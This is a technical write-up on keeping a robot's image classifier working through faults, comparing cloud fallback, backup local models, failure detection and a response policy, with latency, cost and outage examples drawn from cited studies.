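A camera frame is much larger than a compressed feature map. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a self-driving car run some of its models on a server. Three of the sizes below come from the cameras and models in that paper, and the upload times assume 20 Mbit/s.

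| What the device sends | Size | Upload time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted three-channel feature map | 2.4 kB | 1 ms |
| Heavily compressed camera frame, TURBO | 19 kB | 8 ms |
| Uncompressed 224 × 224 frame, the usual input for ResNet-50 | 151 kB | 60 ms |
| Lightly compressed camera frame | 200 kB | 80 ms |
| Uncompressed 640 × 640 frame, TURBO | 1.2 MB | 490 ms |
| Uncompressed 1920 × 1280 frame, TURBO | 7.4 MB | 2,950 ms |

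The robot should shrink each frame to 224 × 224 before sending it. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the server would have to shrink the frame anyway. Compressing the result as a JPEG saves more bandwidth but takes some processing time and lowers accuracy slightly.

The link also has to keep up with the camera. Sending ten 200 kB frames a second takes 16 Mbit/s, compared with 0.19 Mbit/s for feature maps. If the link is too slow, frames queue on the robot and each one is delayed longer than the last.

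### The latency of one frame

The time from capturing a frame to receiving its label is

T = t_capture and encoding + S/B + t_round trip + t_queue + t_inference,

where S is the size of the encoded frame and B is the upload bandwidth. The round trip is the time a message takes to reach the server and a reply takes to come back. The queue is the wait for a free processor on the server.

Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues drove around San Francisco with a laptop and a 5G hotspot for *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2023), and measured a median round trip of 68 ms to a Google server. They also timed DETR-ResNet-101-DC, a large network that finds and labels objects in an image. It took 147 ms on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 859 ms on NVIDIA's Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots.

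A 200 kB frame contains 1.6 million bits, so uploading it at 20 Mbit/s takes 80 ms. The total is

80 + 68 + 147 = 295 ms,

which is 45 ms over the robot's deadline, before any time for encoding or queueing. This slightly overstates the delay, because each message in the test already contained 33.3 kB of data. Subtracting 13 ms for that upload still leaves 282 ms.

Shrinking the frame to 20 kB would solve the problem. The upload would take 8 ms and the total would fall to 223 ms, leaving 27 ms for everything else. The robot needs only a classifier, so it could also use a lighter network, which would help even more. If inference took 29 ms, the total would be 177 ms with the 200 kB frame and 105 ms with the 20 kB one.

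### When the server beats the device

The 29 ms comes from Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026). *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* states that the server returns a result sooner than the device if the network delay is smaller than the difference between their inference times. For the large detector, that difference is 859 − 147 = 712 ms, so in the example the server returns its result well before the device would, though it still misses the deadline.

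In the 2023 tests, all six detectors took at least 302 ms on the Orin, so none would have met a 250 ms deadline on the device. On the server, only the fastest would have met it, taking 238 ms including the example's 148 ms of network delay.

The server has less of an advantage with smaller models. *Managing Bandwidth* (2024) compares five sizes of EfficientDet, a family of object detectors, on the Orin and on an H100, a newer data-centre processor. The server was 2.4 to 10.6 times as fast, but the comparison assumes 200 Mbit/s of upload bandwidth and a 12 ms round trip. The last column below shows the totals recalculated for the slower network in the example.

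| Model | On the Orin | On the server, 200 Mbit/s and 12 ms | On the server, 20 Mbit/s and 68 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 112 ms | 46 ms | 174 ms |
| EfficientDet-D1 | 136 ms | 56 ms | 220 ms |
| EfficientDet-D3 | 325 ms | 77 ms | 349 ms |
| EfficientDet-D5 | 1,067 ms | 117 ms | 533 ms |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 1,955 ms | 184 ms | 879 ms |

On the slower network, the device is faster than the server for the three smallest models. The server is faster for the two largest, but still far too slow for the robot. A robot with a working accelerator that runs a small network therefore gains little speed from the cloud unless the link is very good. If the accelerator is broken, the server should instead be compared with the robot's main processor, which is probably much slower than an Orin.

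Sharma and colleagues tested how these delays affect braking. In a driving simulator, a car, a truck and a motorbike approached an obstacle at 20, 40 and 60 mph with a camera that took 10 frames a second. The on-board Orin took 95 ms to run a medium-sized detector. A dedicated server took 29 ms to run the largest version, and the researchers added network delays they had measured by sending 20 kB frames to an Amazon data centre in Los Angeles.

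With the median delay of 22 ms, the vehicles braked earlier when they used the server. They detected obstacles almost 20 m sooner, partly because the server's model was more accurate. With delays of 55–65 ms, the advantage largely disappeared, and a fast truck braked too late. With delays at or above the 99th percentile, trucks were unsafe even at 40 mph.

The researchers also account for queueing by replacing an inference time τ with τ/(1 − Fτ), where F is the number of frames per second. For the on-board model, this turns 95 ms into 1.9 seconds. That is much too high for a camera, because the formula assumes that frames arrive at random and take widely varying times to process. If frames arrive every 100 ms and each takes 95 ms to process, no queue forms. The braking tests are better evidence than the formula because they used simulated driving.

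For TURBO, Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues tested the idea on real roads by driving a car with three cameras for two hours, using a 5G hotspot and an H100 about 600 miles away. Bandwidth ranged from 0.8 Mbit/s at the 5th percentile to 56 Mbit/s at the 95th, and round-trip times ranged from 60 ms to several hundred milliseconds. They had expected a better connection and suspected the antenna was at fault. At 0.8 Mbit/s, a 20 kB frame takes 200 ms to upload and a 200 kB frame takes two seconds.

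During a good five-minute period, 88% of requests succeeded within the 150 ms limit, and average accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points. The car ran a smaller model on board throughout, so it still had a result for the other 12%. At that rate, a robot whose own model had failed would have lost more than one label a second, although some of those labels would have arrived within its longer 250 ms deadline.

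Bandwidth mattered even more in the team's simulations, in which six models shared the link. When the car sent uncompressed images and divided the bandwidth equally, the camera models gained nothing until the car had well over 2 Gbit/s. With compression and a program that gave bandwidth to the models that would benefit most, accuracy rose by up to 10 points at 150 Mbit/s. Of these two methods, only compression is worth copying for the robot, which has just one model to serve.

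### The slowest frames

The median doesn't show how slow the worst frames are, and those are the most likely to cause trouble. In the 2023 drive, 10% of round trips took at least 336 ms and 1% took at least 3,027 ms. At 10 frames a second, the robot would miss the deadline on more than one frame a second because of the network alone. If the delays were spread evenly, it would also face a delay of three seconds or more about once every 10 seconds. They probably cluster where reception is poor, so the robot would lose many frames in a row.

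Some of that tail may come from the test itself. The laptop sent 30 messages a second and paused only when more than 30 were waiting, so some messages probably spent up to a second in its queue. A robot that drops late frames should do better, but better queue management won't fix a dead spot in the network.

How much a late label matters depends on speed. Sharma and colleagues calculate the distance a vehicle needs to stop as

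s = vT + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, T the delay and a its deceleration. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.2 m with a 295 ms delay and 5.3 m with a three-second one. At half the speed, the three-second delay requires only 2.4 m. Slowing down before switching to the cloud therefore makes late labels less dangerous, and might justify a longer deadline if the operator has tested it.

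### Competing for the same server

The queueing formula is more useful for a shared server, where frames arrive from many robots at unrelated times. If a processor takes 29 ms per frame, the expected time including the queue is 41 ms with one robot, 69 ms with two and 223 ms with three. Four robots send more frames than the processor can handle, so the queue keeps growing. Evenly spaced frames would wait less, but the processor still couldn't keep up with four robots.

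In *Denial of Deadline*, Tavori, Sela and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack that exploits such queues. The attacker is an ordinary customer who sends valid requests and has no access to the model or to other customers' data. The target is a vehicle that runs a small detector on every frame and sends one frame in every five to ten to a larger detector on a shared server. The vehicle ignores any answer that takes longer than 250 ms.

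Bursts totalling about 4,000 requests raised the 99th-percentile latency for other customers from 92 ms to 2 seconds. When the researchers applied these delays to recorded driving videos, tracking quality fell by an average of 7.0 points on HOTA, a 100-point measure of how well software finds objects and follows them from frame to frame. This drop removed nearly all the benefit of using the server.

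The damage ranged from 2.0 to 18.7 points, depending on which part of the video the attack hit. Detection of some objects suffered much more than average, and accuracy on trucks fell by nearly half. Server statistics would look the same in every case, so they can't show how dangerous an attack is.

The service looked available throughout, because the server kept responding and the vehicle's small detector kept producing results on time. A monitor that checks only whether the server responds would have missed the attack. The robot can detect the problem, though not its cause, by counting how many of the server's labels arrive before the deadline.

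A robot in cloud fallback is also more vulnerable than the simulated vehicle because it may have no working detector of its own. Each late answer from the cloud would then leave it without a label.

Tavori and colleagues discuss several defences but test none of them. Enough spare capacity to absorb any burst would work but cost too much. Operators of shared servers could instead limit each customer's requests, refuse excess requests before they join the queue, reserve separate capacity for different customers, or process urgent requests first. The robot's operator could also rent a server that accepts only its own robots. This would keep other customers out of the queue, but the robots would still share the mobile network with everyone nearby.

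A fleet can overload its own server even without an attack. Suppose a faulty update breaks the Head on 100 robots in one city. They would send 1,000 frames a second, and at 29 ms per frame, the server would need at least 29 processors to keep up. If each frame is 200 kB, the robots would also need 1.6 Gbit/s of upload bandwidth, perhaps much of it through the same few phone masts. *Managing Bandwidth* warns of this problem at rush hour, when many vehicles need the network and the cloud at once. Releasing updates to a few robots at a time would at least prevent the operator from causing such a surge.

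### Outages and overloaded assistance

Even an undamaged device can stop working when a remote service it relies on fails. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which provides computing for much of the internet, disrupted many online services. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) mentions users whose Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers had stopped working. Amazon blamed the system that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use.

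The same outage affected internet-connected beds made by Eight Sleep. According to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating*, one customer's bed was stuck in an inclined position, and many customers asked for a way to adjust their beds offline. The bed's motor was fine, but the bed had no local control for changing its position, a task that doesn't need the cloud.

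Two months later, a power cut in San Francisco overloaded the remote staff whom Waymo's self-driving taxis can ask for advice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and later gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they would need to ask less often.

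Waymo said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

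Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026. If 500 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about three and a half minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager told city supervisors the company can add assistants as demand rises. If Waymo did so during the power cut, it didn't prevent the backlog.

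More assistants might not have been enough. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. The assistants may have needed to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Remote staff can't replace the robot's classifier. The median one-way delay between a Waymo car and its assistants is about 150 ms for centres in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad, so the connection alone could take up all the time before the robot's deadline. Remote staff can help a robot that has already stopped, as long as too many other robots aren't waiting for help.

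In a larger failure on 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that a cloud service failed, so this is weak evidence about cloud outages.

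The Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan is better evidence about stopping as a response to failure. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) attributes the halt to safety stops triggered by the suspected failure. The police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of other vehicles running into the back of some of the cars. A delivery robot could also be hit if it stopped halfway across a road after losing contact with its server, so it needs enough local ability to reach the pavement.

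### Privacy

When the robot falls back to the cloud, it sends the server images of its surroundings, so a curious server operator can view them directly instead of having to reconstruct them from feature maps.

Shrinking each frame to 224 × 224 removes some detail and saves bandwidth. The operator can also delete each frame from the server as soon as it has been labelled, and keep on the robot any frames needed to diagnose faults. Using the cloud only while the accelerator is unreliable limits exposure further.

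Remote assistance usually requires a person to look at the frames, while cloud fallback doesn't. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes US Senator Ed Markey's concern that remote staff, some of them overseas, could create privacy, safety and national security risks. If the robot's operator uses both services, it should keep each service's access to images separate.

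### Running costs

The main costs are mobile data and server time. *Managing Bandwidth* estimates $3.88 an hour, with $1.39 for data and $2.49 for renting an H100. TURBO estimates $5.27, with the same server price and $2.78 for data. Both use data prices from the cheapest tenth of countries. At the American consumer price of $0.75 per gigabyte, the data in the 2024 estimate would cost $16.88 an hour, though a large operator could probably negotiate a discount.

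The robot needs less data than a car. Ten 200 kB frames a second add up to 7.2 GB an hour, which costs $5.40 at the American price. With 20 kB frames the cost falls to $0.54, compared with about $0.06 for the usual feature maps. Several robots can share one processor, so the server should cost less than $2.49 an hour per robot.

Moving the work to a server doesn't necessarily reduce energy use. Sharma and colleagues measured 1.66 joules per frame for the largest detector on their server and 0.75 on the Orin. Offloading saves the robot's battery power only if transmitting a frame takes less energy than processing it on board.

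If the fleet uses cloud fallback only for hardware faults, these hourly charges will be small, because such faults are rare. Reserving processors that sit idle until a fault occurs costs more. At $2.49 an hour, one reserved H100 costs about $21,800 a year. Renting a processor only when a robot needs it would be far cheaper, but the robot would have to wait for the processor to start, and none might be available during a widespread failure.

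## Falling back to a smaller local model

When the server is slow or out of reach, the robot can label frames itself with a smaller network. The labels will be less accurate, but they won't depend on the connection to the server. The robot can also use a smaller network when its accelerator is faulty and its main processor is too slow to run the usual network. The number of frames it loses depends on where it stores the smaller network and how quickly its software detects the failure.

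### Warm, cold and progressive backups

A warm backup is a model kept idle in memory, so it can start on the next frame. It takes up memory all the time but uses hardly any computing power. A cold backup stays in storage until the robot needs it, which saves memory but means the robot has to load it first. Some systems use a hot backup, which processes every frame alongside the main model. A second label is then always ready, but the device has to do the computation for both models.

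Larger models take longer to load. *FailLite* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) reports load times for two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, on a server with a graphics processor. The 158 MB version took 594 ms to load and the 806 MB version took 2,294 ms.

With a progressive backup, the software loads the smallest version first, switches to it, and then loads a larger one in the background. With these two models, the robot would have labels again after 594 ms instead of 2,294 ms. But if the software loads one model after the other, full accuracy returns only after 2,888 ms, and the device briefly needs memory for both.

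| Backup | Cost while waiting | Frames lost after detection, at 10 a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot | Memory, computing and energy for a second model | None |
| Warm | Memory | None or one |
| Cold, 158 MB | Storage | About 6 |
| Cold, 806 MB | Storage | About 23 |
| Progressive, 158 MB then 806 MB | Storage | About 6, then lower accuracy for 2.3 s |

The robot's own models are much smaller. If loading time rises linearly with model size, the two ConvNeXt measurements imply a fixed overhead of about 180 ms, and an 8-bit ResNet-50 of 26 MB would take roughly 250 ms to load. This estimate rests on only two data points, but *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge*, by Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues, reports similar times. In its 2025 tests on the Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras, image classifiers took 170 ms to load on average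 and up to 500 ms. With a cold backup, the robot would therefore miss about two to five frames. Since 26 MB is very little memory for a computer that runs neural networks, the robot should keep one small model warm.

A device with less memory can load a cold backup before needing it. *An Availability Management Framework for Microservice-Based Safety-Critical CIoT Systems* (2026) describes software that starts a dormant backup when it detects an anomaly that may precede a failure. On the robot, the trigger could be a rising chip temperature or a weakening radio signal. This works only if the warning comes early enough to load the model, and many crashes give no warning.

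### Choosing a model that fits

A much smaller model is often only slightly less accurate. For example, the smaller ConvNeXt is about a fifth the size of the larger one but has 98% of the larger one's accuracy.

FailLite, the system that Wu and colleagues built, uses such smaller versions as backups for many applications on a group of edge servers. Before anything fails, it gives each critical application a warm backup on a different server from the main model. It looks for the combination of models and servers that maximises

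Σ (accuracy × requests per second),

added up over the critical applications. The combination must fit each server's memory and each application's latency limit, and it must leave some free memory for cold backups.

After a failure there is no time for that search, so FailLite chooses the cold backups with a quicker rule. It calculates

δ = free memory / memory needed for full-size backups.

Suppose three failed applications have full-size models of 800, 400 and 400 MB, and the surviving servers have 800 MB free. Then δ = 800/1,600 = 0.5, so FailLite looks for versions of about 400, 200 and 200 MB. It tries to put each version on the server with the most free memory, and if one doesn't fit, it tries the next smaller version. Finally, it upgrades any model whose server still has room.

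The robot has only one classifier to replace, so it can use the most accurate model that fits its memory and finishes each frame in time. The model has to fit two kinds of memory, which Jenhani, Razmi and Jukan (2026) distinguish in *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems*: flash storage for the weights and working memory for the feature maps during a run. The working memory has to hold the largest set of arrays in use at once.

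A layer with very few weights can still need a lot of working memory. Suppose a layer turns 32 channels of 112 × 112 one-byte values into 16 channels by mixing the channels at each position. It has only 32 × 16 = 512 weights, but its input and output together take up

112 × 112 × (32 + 16) = 602,112 bytes.

The Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W has plenty of storage for the weights but only about 530,000 bytes of working memory, so it couldn't hold both arrays at once.

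Jenhani and colleagues simulated a small image classifier split across 5, 10 or 15 microcontroller boards. When some boards failed, the software searched for working boards with room for copies of the missing layers. It found a workable arrangement in 73% of the failure combinations with five boards, 94% with ten and 100% with fifteen. But one inference on 15 boards took about 2.4 seconds on average, and the simulation left out the time needed to send the copies over the network. The method therefore suits a group of sensors with no tight deadline much better than it suits the robot.

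Choosing a model by memory alone may sacrifice too much accuracy. In *SlimEdge*, Kumar, Raha and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 cameras, each with its own pruned network, and a server that combined their results to identify an object. The unpruned system was 88.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to 60% when they pruned each network just enough to fit its device, but only to 80% when they used a search that also considered accuracy, speed and failed devices. This gap is surprisingly large, because the search has to prune every network at least as much. The two results may come from different simulated devices or different retraining, so they don't show how much the search helped.

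The operator also needs to set a minimum accuracy. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) gives the example of a roadside unit that loses its connection and switches from a cloud model with 96% accuracy to a local model with 87%. The switch takes 50 ms, and the minimum accuracy is 85%. These figures appear to be illustrative, but with a margin this small, a little extra noise in the camera image could push the local model below the minimum.

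### How well FailLite recovered

Wu and colleagues tested FailLite on six servers running 46 applications, half of them critical, with 20% of capacity kept free for backups. They crashed each server in turn by stopping the software that ran the models. FailLite recovered every affected application, with a mean recovery time of 175.5 ms and a 0.6% loss of accuracy.

Full-size backups did worse because they ran out of memory. When every backup was full-size and warm, only 85.9% of the affected applications recovered on average. Full-size cold backups recovered more applications but took 15.8 times as long.

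The researchers then simulated 100 servers running 640 applications. With 10% of capacity spare, full-size backups recovered between 51% and 80% of the affected applications, depending on the mix of warm and cold backups. FailLite still recovered all of the affected applications, but it had to use smaller models, which reduced accuracy by 4.52%.

These losses are relative to the most accurate model in each family. If a full-size model is right 80% of the time, a 0.6% loss reduces that to 79.5%, and a 4.52% loss to 76.4%. Losses could be larger for individual applications, and the average loss reached 7.1% in simulations that used only one class of model.

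Recovery times also vary widely around the mean. One application with a warm backup recovered in 85 ms, while another with a cold backup took 1,316 ms. An operator who needs a particular application back quickly should therefore give it a warm backup.

The tests used edge servers with 256 GB of memory and a fast wired network, so a robot or camera might well recover more slowly. They also covered only crashes. FailLite would not detect a fault in a server that keeps running but produces wrong labels, so the server's software would also need the detectors described earlier.

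FailLite's recovery time excludes the time needed to detect the failure, which was about 65 ms. Including it brings the mean interruption to about 240 ms. A robot with a 250 ms deadline would have almost no time left to label a frame that was in progress when the server crashed.

### Noticing the failure

FailLite detects crashes with heartbeats, short messages that each server sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If two in a row don't arrive, FailLite treats the server as failed. This works well on a reliable wired network, but a wireless network loses messages even when every device is working.

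Suppose a device sends a heartbeat every 50 ms and the network loses 1% of them at random. Software that reacts to two missing heartbeats in a row would raise about seven false alarms an hour. Waiting for four would reduce that to about one every 1,400 hours. But real losses tend to come in bursts, so the software has to wait longer than this calculation suggests.

In the Jetson tests, the computers sent a heartbeat every 50 ms over Wi-Fi. Gudipaty and colleagues used a longer waiting period to avoid false alarms, and detection took 1.5 seconds on average. Switching to a warm backup then took only 3 ms. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so it would travel

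16.7 × 1.5 ≈ 25 m

before its software noticed the failure, and another 5 cm during the switch. Making the switch faster would achieve almost nothing. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel 2.3 m and miss about 15 labels.

The robot expects a label for every frame, so if one hasn't arrived after 200 ms, the watchdog can start the warm backup on the same frame. A small model that takes less than 50 ms would still meet the deadline, as long as the robot has kept the frame. A false alarm results in only one slightly less accurate label, so the watchdog doesn't need to wait for several failures in a row. Heartbeats are more useful for a device that rarely contacts its server, such as a doorbell camera, which might otherwise not detect the failure until someone rings.

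After the switch, the backup may have to share a processor with other models. In the Jetson tests, an object detector ran 17.2% more slowly after it moved to a computer already running another detector, which itself slowed by 9.8%. A smaller version used as the backup ran 11.8% faster than the original model had, but the other detector still slowed by 8%. A model that barely meets its deadline when running alone is therefore a poor backup.

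### Networks that can lose a part

*Guardians of the Deep Fog* (Yousefpour, Devic and colleagues, 2019) describes deepFogGuard, a method meant to keep a neural network split across machines working when one of them fails. It adds links that skip a machine, so that the next one still receives some data if the one before it fails. These links carry data even when nothing has failed, so the method uses more bandwidth.

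In its successor, ResiliNet, the extra links carry data only after a failure. Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *ResiliNet*, also prepared the network for failures by randomly switching off whole machines in simulation during training. If Yᵢ is the output of machine i, the next machine receives

Xᵢ₊₁ = Yᵢ if machine i works, or Yᵢ₋₁ if it has failed.

Both methods were tested on a network that recognises physical activities from body sensors, split across four machines, and on an image classifier split across three.

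| Task | Failed machine | Ordinary split network | deepFogGuard | ResiliNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activities | None | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Activities | First | 8.0% | 64.4% | 93.3% |
| Activities | Second | 8.0% | 22.5% | 95.6% |
| Activities | First and second | 7.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Images | None | 86.6% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Images | First | 10.3% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Images | Second | 9.9% | 62.8% | 59.2% |

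The special training helped greatly with the activity data but did not help consistently with images. Neither method helped when two neighbouring machines failed, because the extra links skip only one machine.

ResiliNet wouldn't help the robot much. If the Head failed, the robot would send its camera frame straight to the Tail, but running the whole network on the server should be more accurate. If the server failed, ResiliNet would provide no fallback, because it is designed for systems where the last machine, in the cloud, is always available. It also covers only machines that stop, so a Head that sends corrupt feature maps would not trigger the extra links.

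*MEL* is closer to what the robot needs. Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues (2025), in *MEL*, trained two small models that can each produce a label alone or work together through a third, combining part. They trained all three at once by minimising

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₁₂L₁₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the small models, L₁₂ is the error of the combination, and the λ values set the importance of each. Training the combination together with the small models encourages them to learn different things, so that each can make up for some of the other's mistakes.

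On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the two models scored 73.7% and 74.3% alone and 77.7% together. The original network scored 77.6% but was more than twice the size of the combination. After a failure, MEL keeps 95.6% of the models' combined accuracy (the paper's headline figure) if the better model remains, and 94.9% if the other does.

A model of the same size trained by itself scored 74.7%, slightly more than either small model. MEL is therefore worth using only if both small models will be available much of the time. It also did less well on a harder set of photographs with 608 classes, where a combination of similar size scored 67.7% and the original network scored 73.5%.

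The robot could run one small model on its accelerator and the other on its main processor. If either chip failed, it would still have a label without loading another model. The paper's tests used separate servers, though, so the operator would have to check how well this works on a single robot. The robot would also have to detect failures faster than in the Jetson tests, where a system of this kind took about 6 seconds over Wi-Fi.

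Another option is to give the backup model an easier task. When the researchers trained the small models to sort the same photographs into 20 broad groups instead of 100 classes, the models scored 82.0% and 83.6%. Some of this gain arises because a model that mistakes one kind of tree for another still gets the group right. But to decide whether to brake, a robot may only need to detect that a person is ahead.

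### When the backup fails for the same reason

A backup model is much less useful if the same fault can stop both it and the main model. Suppose each model is down for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for one hour in a million. But if 10% of the main model's downtime comes from faults in a part that both models use, both will be down for about one hour in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

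A small model that runs on the same faulty accelerator as the main model can fail for the same reason. It may still work if the fault is a broken multiplier that it doesn't use, but a chip that can't load one model may not be able to load another. An early exit has the same weakness and also shares the main network's first layers. The robot should therefore keep its backup ready on a different processor and run a known-answer test there before relying on it.

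Two models on different processors can still share a camera, a battery and an operating system. Models trained on the same images may also make many of the same mistakes. A smaller version of the main model is therefore weak protection against a poster crafted to fool the main model.

*Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system that predicted temperatures for refrigerated goods on a small local computer. Because the model ran locally, predictions continued through an internet outage of 22.4 hours. A flat battery stopped them for 16.9 hours and a faulty power cable for 12 hours. Another fault stopped them for 48.7 hours, until someone gave the computer a fixed network address. A second model on the same computer would have been exposed to the same three faults, so it would not have prevented these interruptions. The software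 also made predictions only when readings arrived from one of the two sensors, so it would have stopped if that sensor had failed, even with the other still working.

The iPhone 16e barcode reports show how several apparent backups can depend on the same component. According to *VNDetectBarcodesRequest fails on every frame*, the developers first used an Apple camera function that stopped finding barcodes without reporting an error, while the preview still looked normal. They switched to a second function, which also failed but reported the Neural Engine error described earlier. On an affected phone, a third function started normally and then recognised nothing. The developers suspect that the first two failures had a common cause somewhere below both functions.

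The graphics processor should have been the real alternative. The phone listed it as supported and accepted the request to use it, even though the weights for it were missing. The same test fails on a healthy phone, so the developers could have found the problem before they needed the backup by running the model on each processor listed as supported.

This is one developer's account of a rare failure, and the root cause is unknown. To detect the failure in the third function, the developers added a timer that raises an alarm if the phone recognises nothing for 10 seconds. The alarm also goes off when the scanner works but no barcode is in view. Scanning a stored picture of a barcode would show whether the scanner is broken, if the function allows it.

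Moving work to another processor can be very quick when the software supports it. *QEIL v2* (2026) reports simulated failures in which a system resumed work 78 ms after losing a neural processor and 124 ms after losing a graphics processor, without losing any requests. Its software could reassign each layer to the remaining processors, which the barcode developers couldn't do.

### When no model is reliable

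When the robot has no classifier it can trust, for example because mud covers the camera or every backup has failed its known-answer test, it can fall back on fixed rules that need no neural network. The simplest is to brake whenever a distance sensor detects something closer than the robot's stopping distance.

With the stopping formula used earlier, a delay of 50 ms and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the robot needs

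1.5 × 0.05 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 0.83 m

to stop from 1.5 m/s. From 0.5 m/s, it needs only 0.11 m. Slowing down therefore makes a simple rule much safer, although the robot needs an extra margin for errors in the sensor and for anything moving towards it.

Engineers can test such a rule far more thoroughly than a neural network, and it has no large file of weights to corrupt. But it responds to a cyclist and a lamp post in the same way, and the sensor may miss a glass door or the edge of a kerb. The rule should run on a separate small processor that can apply the brakes directly, so that a crash of the main computer doesn't disable it.

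Handing over to a person works best when there is no tight deadline. If a shop's scanner stops working, an assistant can type the number printed under the barcode. A remote operator is too slow to meet the robot's deadline, so the robot should stop first, then send its location, recent images and the reason for the alarm. If the link is down or the camera is useless, somebody may have to go to the robot.

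A safe stop is the last resort, but stopping immediately isn't always safe. Suppose the robot loses its last reliable model in the middle of an 8 m road. It can reach the pavement, 4 m away, in 2.7 seconds at its normal speed or 8 seconds at 0.5 m/s. Continuing slowly while the distance sensor shows a clear path is probably safer than standing in traffic like the Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan. The robot can do this without a classifier if it has stored the route to the pavement and can measure its own movement. If something blocks the way, it has to stop and make itself visible.

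Before it enters the road, the robot can reduce this risk by checking that its warm backup has recently passed a known-answer test. Once it reaches the pavement, it should stop where people can get past, switch on its warning lights and report its position. Brakes that need power only to release will hold it on a slope even if the battery runs out.

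## Setting and testing the response policy

A response policy sets in advance what the robot does after each diagnosis, so its software doesn't have to choose a response while a frame is waiting to be processed. This policy assumes that the robot keeps a small model loaded and ready to run on its main processor, authenticates everything it sends, and can brake under a separate rule based on distance-sensor readings.

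### How much time the robot has

Car engineers base the time limit for handling a fault on how soon it could cause an accident. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, uses the fault tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the dangerous event that may follow. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than this interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies the same limit to the switch from a car's normal driving system to its backup. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts this approach to internet-connected devices, so it is reasonable to use it for a robot too.

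Suppose the robot's classifier fails when a cyclist has stopped 2 m ahead. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would hit the cyclist in 1.33 seconds. Braking takes one second, which leaves 0.33 seconds to detect the fault and react. The 200 ms watchdog is fast enough, but a known-answer test that runs once a second may not be. At 0.5 m/s, the robot has 4 seconds and needs only 0.33 to brake, so it has about 3.7 seconds to detect the fault and react. (The calculation is slightly cautious, because a braking robot takes longer to reach the cyclist.)

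### The policy table

The immediate action must produce a label or start the brakes before the current frame's deadline. If an alarm lasts beyond one frame, the robot also slows to 0.5 m/s. The follow-up times are design choices that the operator should adjust after testing.

| Diagnosis | Immediate action | Follow-up | Time for the follow-up | Return to normal when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
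| Unknown | Use the small model | Run the six checks | 1 minute, then stop somewhere safe and call the operator | A check finds the cause and the repair works |
| Transient hardware fault | Run the frame again | Log the error | Before the frame's deadline | The second run passes |
| Intermittent hardware fault | Use the small model | Switch off the suspect column or the whole accelerator | 1 minute | The parts still in use pass repeated tests |
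| Permanent accelerator fault | Use the small model, then add cloud fallback | Reload, restart, then switch off the faulty column | Until the delivery ends | The accelerator passes its known-answer tests |
| One flipped bit in the weights | Use the small model | Reload the layer | 1 second | The hash and known-answer test pass |
| Deliberate change to the model | Go to a safe stopping place using the distance sensor | Restart, restore a signed copy, replace the keys | Seconds to stop, no limit on the repair | The operator approves |
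| Software error | Use the small model if it passes its test | Go back to an approved release and halt the update across the fleet | Until the delivery ends | The input that failed gives the right answer |
| Late or missing labels | Use the small model for that frame | Enter local mode if fewer than 80 of 100 labels are on time | 10 seconds | At least 95 of 100 test labels are on time |
| Rejected tag | Discard the map and use the small model | Reconnect with new keys; after a second rejection, enter local mode and try another network | 1 minute | 100 maps in a row pass |
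| Crafted input | Ignore the label and rely on the distance sensor | Report the image and location | Until the robot has passed the object | The labels and the distance sensor agree |
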